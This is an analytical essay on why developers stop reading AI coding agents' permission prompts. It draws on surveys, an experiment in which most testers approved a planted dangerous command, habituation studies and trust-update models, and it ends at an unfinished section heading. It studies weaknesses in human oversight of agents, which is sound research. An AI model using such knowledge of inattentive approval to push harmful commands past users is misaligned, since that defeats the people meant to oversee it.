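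*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying its output, and an institution that has its own stake in the result. The worker's net gain from verifying is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that checking finds the error, times the value of redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. This has the same form as q × d × L − c. In the paper's illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. Some workers will therefore check nothing even when the institution would gain from their checking.

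A small change in ability can move a worker from doing a task by hand to delegating it without any checks. In this account, that can happen even if the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. When Huang and colleagues add workers who overestimate the AI's reliability, AI makes outcomes worse for the institution in a wider range of cases. A more capable AI can also make outcomes worse, because it leads people who are poor at spotting errors to delegate work they used to do themselves.

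In the main version of the model, workers who already delegate reduce their checking to zero gradually, because a very small check takes almost no effort. Approval prompts differ because even a glance requires an interruption. Since every check brings that interruption, however brief the check, a user would be more likely to go from a real check straight to none, which is roughly what turning off the prompts does.

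Huang and colleagues show how real data could fill in the model, using the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts' labels on 17 cases, and the AI alone matched them on 14. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time per case. In the model, these results correspond to a detection rate of about 9%. That estimate is only an illustration, because it rests on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the assisted clinician. Still, institutions should worry about a pattern in which clinicians save time but patients are harmed by the errors.

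An institution can try to close the gap by sharing more of the benefit of success with workers, or by rewarding verification where it can observe it. The second approach is awkward for approval prompts, because an employer can easily count how many a developer answers, but rewarding those answers would mostly encourage clicking through them.

### What practitioners say decides a permission

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what makes them grant or refuse a request. The percentages below are of the 107 survey respondents who answered the permission questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

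| Response | Circumstance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely to grant | The access is read-only | 98.1% |
| | The scope is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
| | They trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | The agent wants to delete files | 69.2% |
| | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
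| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Root or sudo access (full control of the machine) | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

Most of these answers are about what could go wrong. Respondents mentioned bounded access and an isolated environment equally often, and both limit L. Far fewer mentioned trust in the tool or vendor. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. The 67.3% who were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task seem to treat the mismatch as a sign that q is higher than usual.

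Repeated approval would be reasonable evidence of what people want if they applied these criteria to each request, but their accounts of how they read the prompts make it doubtful that they do. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them. Some looked mainly at one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. People did report more scrutiny when the risk was higher. For requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they looked harder, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests, though a person has to read at least part of a prompt to notice that it is unexpected.

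In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. People may feel attentive because they study the alarming requests, or they may overestimate their attention. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The interviews contain examples of every explanation in the cost model. Two interviewees and 31.8% of survey respondents paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. This is learned trust, although "several" is very few by the standard of the 3/n bound. After five clean runs, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. One of these two interviewees also said they could not go through all the requests, and a third reviewed them manually but found it exhausting. For others the problem was time. One complained that the agent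 stops being fast if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver, said they read nothing, tested the result afterwards and shipped it.

People can be hard to sort into these groups. The interviewee who couldn't go through all the requests worried about permissions at first, noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things, and then "stopped caring". They may have learned that such requests were safe, or the prompts may have become too familiar to notice, and even they might not know which. Users can also become more cautious over time, as another interviewee did after reading horror stories about agents.

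Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and that tools shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same answer given automatically. This seems right. If a tired user approves 50 commands without reading them, a product that learns permissions from past clicks would treat those approvals as standing permission.

A larger survey casts further doubt on learned trust as the main explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without close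 review, compared with 67% of the rest. Many of these developers therefore check the agent's finished code more closely than the commands that produced it.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who didn't. If careless approval came from thinking that agents are safe, the first group should have been more careful. Heavy use could explain part of the difference, since heavy users hear more stories and face more prompts, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approvers may also see more incidents because they cause them. Still, 62% of all respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, so a belief that nothing can go wrong can't account for much of the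 64% rate of careless approval.

The same survey gives some support to the idea that effort and fatigue lead users to stop confirming. Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and agreement was somewhat higher among those who found approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding. The correlation was only 0.22, and it concerns approving code rather than commands. Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of their submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise suspect, which was probably necessary but makes it harder to know whom the remaining 203 represent.

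### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would separate the effect of an agent's successes from the effect of the prompts that normally accompany them. One group of users would approve 200 harmless actions one at a time. Another would watch the agent complete the same 200 actions without any prompts. Both would then be asked to approve a harmful action. If both groups approved it equally often, and more often than people new to the agent, the agent's good record would be enough to explain the carelessness. If the group that had answered prompts approved it more often, repeated prompting would be adding to the carelessness.

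Asking users to estimate q for each kind of action would also help. If users are learning to trust the agent, their estimates should fall, and they should then check less. A tired user may still estimate that one database command in 100 is dangerous and then approve the dangerous one. Experimenters could also tell users the true q. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, participants knew the risk of compromise when they decided whether to protect a simulated bank account with two-factor authentication, and the researchers measured how long the protection took. If users knew the true q and still didn't read approval prompts, the reason would have to be something other than a mistaken belief about the agent.

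Changing the agent and the confirmation prompt separately would distinguish trust from habituation. If users get a new agent with no track record but the same prompt, their trust should partly reset, while any habit of clicking through should survive. If they get a redesigned prompt with a familiar agent, the habit should partly reset and the trust should survive. Wu and colleagues propose testing for fatigue by checking whether people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If they do, a night's sleep should restore some of the lost attention, whereas trust based on a good record should persist overnight.

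Users who stop confirming because it takes too much time and effort should start again when circumstances change. Someone who turns prompts off because four agents are waiting or a deadline is close has a reason to turn them back on when they are running one agent and the deadline has passed. Wu and colleagues also suggest that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it may review its requests less closely. Those developers would still be checking the agent's work, so a study that measured only their answers to prompts would make them look more careless than they are.

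None of this would show by itself that users check too little, because that depends on how much checking is worth doing. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while they handle others. When applied to earlier data, its model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which the paper presents as evidence against complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring. Users who check less over time may be moving closer to the best strategy or further from it.

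Companies that sell coding agents may already record how long users take to answer each prompt. Comparing those times across different kinds of prompt could help distinguish users who trust the agent with certain actions from users who have stopped reading. A developer who trusts the agent with tests but not with deletions should answer test prompts quickly and slow down when the agent asks to delete a folder. A developer who has stopped reading will answer both at about the same speed.

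## Do people keep reading prompts they see again and again?

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% that August. The company takes a rate this high as a sign that many people approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because someone who reads every prompt will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions are harmless.

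### Approval rates for commands and plans

Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, one of which proposes a harmful action. Users also refuse some harmless actions, perhaps because the command is a clumsy way to do the job or because they want something else done first. If this user refuses 29 harmless actions, their approval rate is 97.0% if they also refuse the harmful one and 97.1% if they miss it, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points.

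In general, if q is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of harmless actions that users refuse, then

refusal rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f

When q is small, f accounts for almost all refusals. The 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse are therefore mostly for harmless commands that they dislike.

For the same reason, the fall in refusals from 7% to 3% doesn't necessarily mean that people were reading less. Newer models may propose fewer commands that users dislike. Allow-rules should have raised the refusal rate, since each rule removes routine prompts and leaves a larger share of unusual ones. Anthropic doesn't say what period or how many prompts either figure covers, so part of the change could also come from how it counted.

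Claude Code can also show the user a written plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more than commands. The figure shows that users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. But a plan is the agent's guess at what the user wants from a whole task, and rejecting it may just be a request for changes. If a third of plans but only one in fifty commands need changes, a user who reads both with equal care will still reject far more plans.

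Plans are also easier to judge. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format they class as least informative. Plans, and diffs that show exactly which lines of a file would change, give the user the most information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt in full and still approve something harmful. A low detection rate can therefore come from prompts that give users too little information as well as from users who don't read.

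### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring detection directly requires showing people an action that is dangerous or looks dangerous. Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, not in their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

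The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the two cells in which tester and model disagreed, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

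The gap is too large to be due to chance, since with 1,053 testers the 95% confidence interval for the human detection rate runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. The testers also added little to what the model caught. They refused six of the 116 commands the model allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate only from the model's 89.0% to 89.6%.

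Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, then late in a session they were only about 2 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been careless from the start, because in a session of fixed length, someone who clicks Yes at once gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. If only readers ever refuse, and always at the same rate, their share would have to be 3.4 times smaller among the late testers than among the early ones to produce a fall from 17%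 to 5%. That difference is large but possible. Late testers may also have been working on longer tasks or been eager to finish.

Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of the two groups either. If 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, the 5% rate is fairly solid because it represents about 15 refusals, but if only 40 did, it represents just two. The explanation that the late commands were harder to recognize looks unlikely. The model's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so the commands were at least no harder for the model.

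The overall figure of 13.6% doesn't depend on any of this, but it may not apply directly to ordinary users. The files weren't the testers' own, and their pay presumably didn't depend on protecting them, which should make them less careful than a developer working on a company's database. They also knew less about what belonged in the project, so an out-of-place command may have been harder to notice. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It's unclear how much they knew about shell commands, since the article describes them as professional testers, while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers".

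As with its figures on settings, Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low number for human review. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they were a kind the model was especially good at spotting. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused or the model would have blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These gaps affect the comparison with the model more than the human result. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve most of them.

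### Why people did better in a shorter experiment

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment that simulated a day of everyday work, one group of 34 people decided whether to approve each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group refused these 59.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% for actions that the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

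Their answers also depended on what the agent wanted to do, which wouldn't happen if they were clicking by reflex. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but seems harmless enough. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences could explain why these participants did better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, so participants didn't have to work out what a command would do. Nearly two in five prompts were out of scope, whereas Anthropic's testers could see dozens of ordinary commands before the one that mattered. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get bored.

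A second group in the same experiment answered fewer prompts, because a model approved eight of the harmless actions for them. These 44 people refused 53.9% of the out-of-scope actions, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts. If the number of prompts were the main problem, they should have refused more. The samples are too small for the difference between the groups to mean much, but removing eight prompts from a short session didn't produce a large improvement. Fatigue may set in only after far more than 18 prompts.

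### Careful with code, less careful with commands

The evidence on developers working on their own projects is mostly self-reported. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types listed in the survey included accessing customer or proprietary data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands.

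Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap. In their survey, 73.9% of developers said they manually reviewed an agent's changes, far more than said they read permission requests carefully. This suggests that these developers had not stopped paying attention in general.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may instead be that people who inspect diffs are more careful in general. Only six of the 76 combinations of practice and action type in the study showed a reliable association. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation when reviewing code more likely to approve requests to read secrets without close review.

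Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more of the remaining requests without close review. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with approval of seven types of action, and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations. The correlations were modest, from 0.16 to 0.43. Autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was associated with less careful approval of all seven types of action, while autonomy in documentation and research was associated with none. Developers who granted more autonomy also did not use more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access.

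The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where mistakes could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven action types.

The main limit of the survey for studying repeated use is that it asked each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone's reviewing changed over time. It also didn't ask about allow-rules, so two developers with the same habits could be answering very different sets of prompts. A quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar or low-risk, and Wu and colleagues don't treat it as a mistake.

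### Habituation to security warnings

Researchers studied how repetition affects attention long before coding agents existed, mostly using security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. If approval prompts work the same way, the decline begins well before users could have learned whether the agent is reliable.

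*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains how this happens. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it. When they later see something similar, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, people respond to the remembered version and look less closely at the screen. They don't decide to do this and may not notice it, unlike the developer in the cost model, who skips a prompt because reading it isn't worth ten seconds.

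Vance and colleagues tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week to see whether the effect lasts beyond a single laboratory session. Attention to the warnings declined overall. It partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the decline. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) also reported that the pattern holds across a week, and concluded that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones.

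The 2018 study also included a three-week field experiment to test whether people make worse decisions when they look less closely at warnings. Participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went by, but those who saw warnings that changed in appearance kept heeding them at a high rate. This experiment is closer to approval prompts than the brain scans are, because people were deciding whether to let software do something on a device.

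People may not read permission requests very well even the first time. Felt and colleagues' 2012 study of Android permissions is the best-known work on this, and Salerno and colleagues summarize the Android research as showing limited attention and comprehension. If someone never understood a request, repetition can't reduce their careful reading by as much.

Vance and colleagues criticized earlier laboratory studies for showing people far more warnings in one sitting than they would normally see. That criticism is fair for security warnings, but a developer using a coding agent may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon, so the earlier studies may be the more relevant ones here.

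### Repeated alerts in clinics

Medical software also interrupts people many times a day, and its records cover years of real work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and mid-2013. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders, which recommended things like vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, too few for changes in that rate to show much.

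Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 25% of reminders would be expected to accept about 12% with two more per visit (25% × 0.7 × 0.7). Acceptance also dropped by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference, which suggests that a busy schedule wasn't the cause.

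However, the study found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a reminder just because it had been around for a while. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and expected acceptance to peak early and then decline, but it didn't. Six reminders aren't many, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that familiarity alone reduces attention.

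These results could be reconciled if clinicians respond to how informative an alert is. A new reminder appears for a different patient each time and may be useful for any of them. A repeated reminder for the same patient is often about something the clinician has already considered and rejected, so dismissing it quickly can be reasonable. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. But they compared different clinicians, so another difference between those who received many repeats and those who received few could also explain the result.

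Timing also seems to matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 qualitative study, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. A developer whose agent asks for permission while they are writing an email is in much the same situation.

### Counter-evidence from browser warnings

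The main evidence that repetition doesn't always make people ignore warnings is Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study, which recorded what people did when their own browsers warned them about a website. These were ordinary users who had presumably seen such warnings before, yet how often they heeded them varied greatly with the warning's design. If repetition always made people click through, design would make little difference in the long run.

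Laboratory results on warning design are mixed. According to Vance and colleagues' review of earlier work, people in a 2007 experiment ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position. A 2011 comparison of several browser warnings found no significant differences between designs, because people heeded all of them poorly.

The appearance of a browser warning is also a sign of possible danger, because the browser shows it when it has found something suspicious. A coding agent in a manual mode asks before harmless and harmful commands alike, so the user can judge the danger only from the prompt's text. The browser results therefore give some reason to think that people would heed a prompt that appeared only for unusual actions, but less reason to think they would heed one that appears every few minutes.

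### Which findings apply when the command keeps changing?

Most of these studies repeated the same message, whereas an approval prompt keeps the same box, buttons and question while the command inside it changes. People have to look at the command to notice that it is new, so the change may not attract fresh attention.

Vance and colleagues summarize two older experiments that tested something close to this. In the first, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up the next year, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed to about a third. The similarity between the 14% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is probably a coincidence, since one study measured whether people noticed a change and the other whether they refused a command.

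People can also answer a new prompt the way they answered earlier ones. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed participants who remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk or context was different. A developer who has approved forty test runs might approve a deletion in the same way.

Habituation can spread between different kinds of message. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and one fMRI study in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. By default, approval prompts for running tests and for deleting a folder look alike and require the same kind of response, so habituation seems likely to spread easily between them.

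The studies of warnings that change in appearance are harder to apply to approval prompts. Those warnings changed colour, gained a symbol, or wobbled and zoomed as they appeared, so people could notice the change without reading anything. In an approval prompt, a new command changes only a line of text. Anthropic's low detection rate is consistent with that change being too small to regain people's attention, but doesn't prove it. Some testers may have read the dangerous command and approved it anyway, because they didn't understand it or because the files weren't theirs. Eye tracking could distinguish these testers from those who never looked at the command.

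The clinical findings apply best to prompts that repeat almost word for word, such as the tenth request to run the same tests. Paying less attention to these prompts does little harm as long as the command really is the same. The findings are less applicable to a rare dangerous command, because a clinician who ignores a reminder usually leaves things as they are, whereas a developer who clicks Yes lets the agent act.

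Overnight recovery comes from how attention works rather than from any particular message, so it probably applies to AI confirmation prompts too. If it does, a developer whose detection rate fell to 5% late in a session should catch more the next morning, though by the end of the week probably less than the 17% that fresh testers caught.

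## How does trust change with each success and failure?

Repeated prompts wear down attention however well the agent performs, but trust broadly depends on performance, rising when the agent's actions work and falling when they don't. In experiments, a failure usually changes trust more than a success does, and trust settles as people gain experience. But participants could generally see how well the automation was doing, while someone approving an agent's commands often can't.

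### Faults in a simulated milk plant

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust back at least to Muir's work in 1987. To study how trust develops, Muir used a simulated plant that pasteurised raw milk. Operators could run its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust after each session.

Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments with this task in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators can correct for a constant error. For the same reason, a developer might lose less trust in an agent that always gets the date format wrong than in one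 that occasionally does.

Lee and Moray used a similar plant to follow trust from trial to trial. They introduced temporary and continuous faults, and the effects of each lasted several trials. In Lee and See's summary, trust drops after a temporary fault and then gradually recovers. With a continuous fault, it keeps dropping until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. Trust can then rise again even though the fault is still there, but in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment it didn't return to its previous level.

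In their equations, the loss of trust fades exponentially. For illustration, if 80% of the loss carries over from each trial to the next, a fault that lowers trust by 20 points still leaves it about seven points lower five trials later and two points lower after ten.

Operators' use of the automatic controllers followed their trust in the controllers minus their confidence in their own manual control. Two developers might both rate their trust in an agent to write database queries at 70 out of 100. If one rates her confidence in writing them herself at 90 and the other rates his at 40, she will tend to write the queries and he will tend to delegate them. John Lee (1992) reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that a model of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. The model also included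 a fixed bias for each person, which corresponded to their general attitude towards automation, so changes in trust account for only part of the fit.

Similarly, a study of car navigation found that the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. However, the pasteurisation operators chose between automatic and manual control and had no option to approve each action. The results are therefore better evidence about when people delegate than about when they stop confirming.

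In the plant, a fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is some encouraging evidence that people can trust one function while distrusting another, at least when the parts are visibly separate. A coding agent's work on tests and its work on databases come from the same model through the same prompt, so developers may find it harder to judge its competence at each one separately.

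When trust adjusts slowly, people trust a system too much for a while after it gets worse, and too little for a while after it improves.

The order in which Muir found trust to develop looks unreliable. Based on research on close relationships, Muir expected trust in a machine to rest first on its predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith that it would cope with new situations. The 1996 experiments found the opposite order. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith wasn't the best predictor of trust. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* lists this as a failed replication. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) found that dependability predicted trust best in general. It also found that faults in the plant had relatively small effects,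 though the first of its three experiments had only 12 participants. The evidence that trust falls and recovers is stronger, but the size of these changes seems to depend heavily on the task and the people.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple formula for how trust changes after each outcome. It uses the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two values, α and β. Here α represents the evidence in the system's favour and β the evidence against it. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

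trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Both weights, and the starting values of α and β, differ from person to person. Someone who starts with α = β = 2 and has weights w_s = 1 and w_f = 3 would change as follows:

| Stage | α | β | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
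| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |
| After another failure | 30 | 8 | 0.79 |

The second failure costs about half as much trust as the first, because it comes on top of a longer record. But getting back to 0.86 again takes another 18 successes. In general, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is

(w_f / w_s) × trust / (1 − trust)

For this person, offsetting one failure takes three successes at a trust of 0.50 and 57 at 0.95. High trust is therefore slow to rebuild, even if each failure lowers it only slightly.

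A sharp drop in trust after a failure doesn't prove that someone has overreacted. Even if they gave successes and failures equal weight, at a trust of 0.86 they would lose six times as much trust after a failure as they would gain after a success, because the failure is more surprising. Guo and Yang estimated that most of their participants gave failures more weight than successes (w_f > w_s), which makes the difference larger.

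Unequal weights also affect where trust ends up. If the system's reliability r stays constant, then after many outcomes trust approaches

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, this equals r. With the weights in the example, an agent that gets 95% of its actions right ends up with a trust of 0.86. A person's trust can therefore stabilize and still be too low. This assumes that a trust rating of 0.86 means the person expects 86% of actions to succeed, but people filling in a trust scale may not mean that.

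The formula has no threshold at which trust collapses. Lee and See mention some evidence that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, and the level probably depends on the task.

### How well the count predicts people's ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones in an earlier experiment. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones flagged possible threats and were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

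The model predicted a person's ratings by starting from the patterns of the other 38 people and adjusting to that person's first ten ratings. After that, it received one new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series approach and 0.139 for another model, Optimo. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a new rating only every 25 trials.

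This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. Most people's trust settled after the early trials, so predicting that each person would repeat their last rating might have done well, and Guo and Yang didn't include that comparison. They also removed some of the information the rival models normally use, such as when people intervened, so that all three models used only the drones' performance.

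The researchers sorted participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust much as the model predicts, oscillators' ratings swung widely, and disbelievers' ratings stayed low throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. One of the two measures used for sorting was the model's prediction error, so the Bayesian group follows the model partly by definition. The group's name also overstates its resemblance to an ideal Bayesian learner, who would give each success and failure the same weight when estimating reliability.

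Ratings change less smoothly after individual outcomes than the formula implies. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

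On average, people's reports moved about half as far as an equal-weight version of the same counting rule would predict (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that moved, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount. Biswas and colleagues point out that this second figure leaves out every case in which people reported no change, so it doesn't show that people learned almost perfectly whenever they learned something.

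Some of the unchanged reports may just be rounding. If someone's initial belief of 80% carries the weight of ten observations and is still 80% after nine outcomes, one more success should raise it only to 81%, which may seem too small a change to move a slider for, while a failure should lower it to 76%. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. A user's trust in an agent may likewise stay the same through many ordinary successes and then shift noticeably after one surprise. If so, asking users after every action how much they trust an agent would reveal little until something went wrong.

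### When the user can't see what happened

Guo and Yang state that they assume the user learns immediately whether each action succeeded and the system's ability stays constant. Everyday use of AI agents often breaks these assumptions. Their own example of a household robot doesn't fully fit the first one. The robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has since moved, and the person discovers the mistake only on arriving at the surgery. That person does eventually learn of the error, but users never discover some of a coding agent's harmful actions.

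In the model, a failure that the user doesn't notice counts as a success, so it adds to α instead of β. If an agent is right 95% of the time but the user notices only one in five of its failures, the user sees a failure rate of 1%, and with equal weights their trust approaches 0.99. A user who weights failures three times as heavily as successes still ends up at 0.97. To reach 0.95, they would have to give each failure they notice about five times the weight of a success.

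Users' strong reactions to the failures they see may therefore partly make up for the ones they miss, though the same reactions look like a bias when every outcome is visible. This only works if users see some of the failures. When they almost never notice a kind of harm, such as a data leak, their trust keeps rising however often the harm occurs.

A user who approves an action without reading it and never learns the result gains no evidence, so α and β should stay the same. For example, a developer starts at α = β = 2, approves 500 actions and properly checks 20 of them, finding all 20 fine. With w_s = 1, her trust is 0.92 if she counts only those 20, but above 0.99 if she counts all 500 as successes. Likewise, n in the 3/n bound on the chance of harm should include only actions whose outcome she knows.

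Reading a prompt can also reveal a failure before it does any damage. A developer who refuses a command that would have deleted the wrong folder learns something about the agent that a colleague who clicked Yes might miss. Two people with the same agent and the same weights can therefore come to trust it differently because one of them checks more. Low trust in turn encourages checking. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted. Lee and See suggest that people monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust in it may keep growing despite occasional faults.

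Delays also make it harder for users to adjust their trust. If a bug appears three weeks after the agent wrote the code, the user has to work out which action caused it, and whether the agent or a person was responsible, before they know whether to trust the agent less on that kind of task.

Model updates break the assumption that an agent's ability is constant. For example, an equal-weight user who starts at α = β = 2 and sees 190 successes in 200 actions has a trust of 0.94. If an update then lowers the agent's reliability on this user's tasks to 80%, trust would fall only to 0.91 after 50 more actions, including ten failures. A newer user who had seen 19 successes in 20 actions before the update would drop from 0.88 to 0.82 over the same 50 actions. The first user's estimate corrects more slowly because it is based on a longer record, even though that record made it more accurate before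 the update.

If the update improves the agent instead, the veteran stays too cautious for longer. In Lee and Moray's approach, old experience fades, so a long history doesn't slow people's adjustment in this way. Guo and Yang's model predicted ratings better in the drone experiment, but each drone's reliability presumably stayed constant there, as their model assumes, and under that condition it helps to count all past experience. We can't tell from their result which model would do better after an update.

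### Does an early failure do lasting damage?

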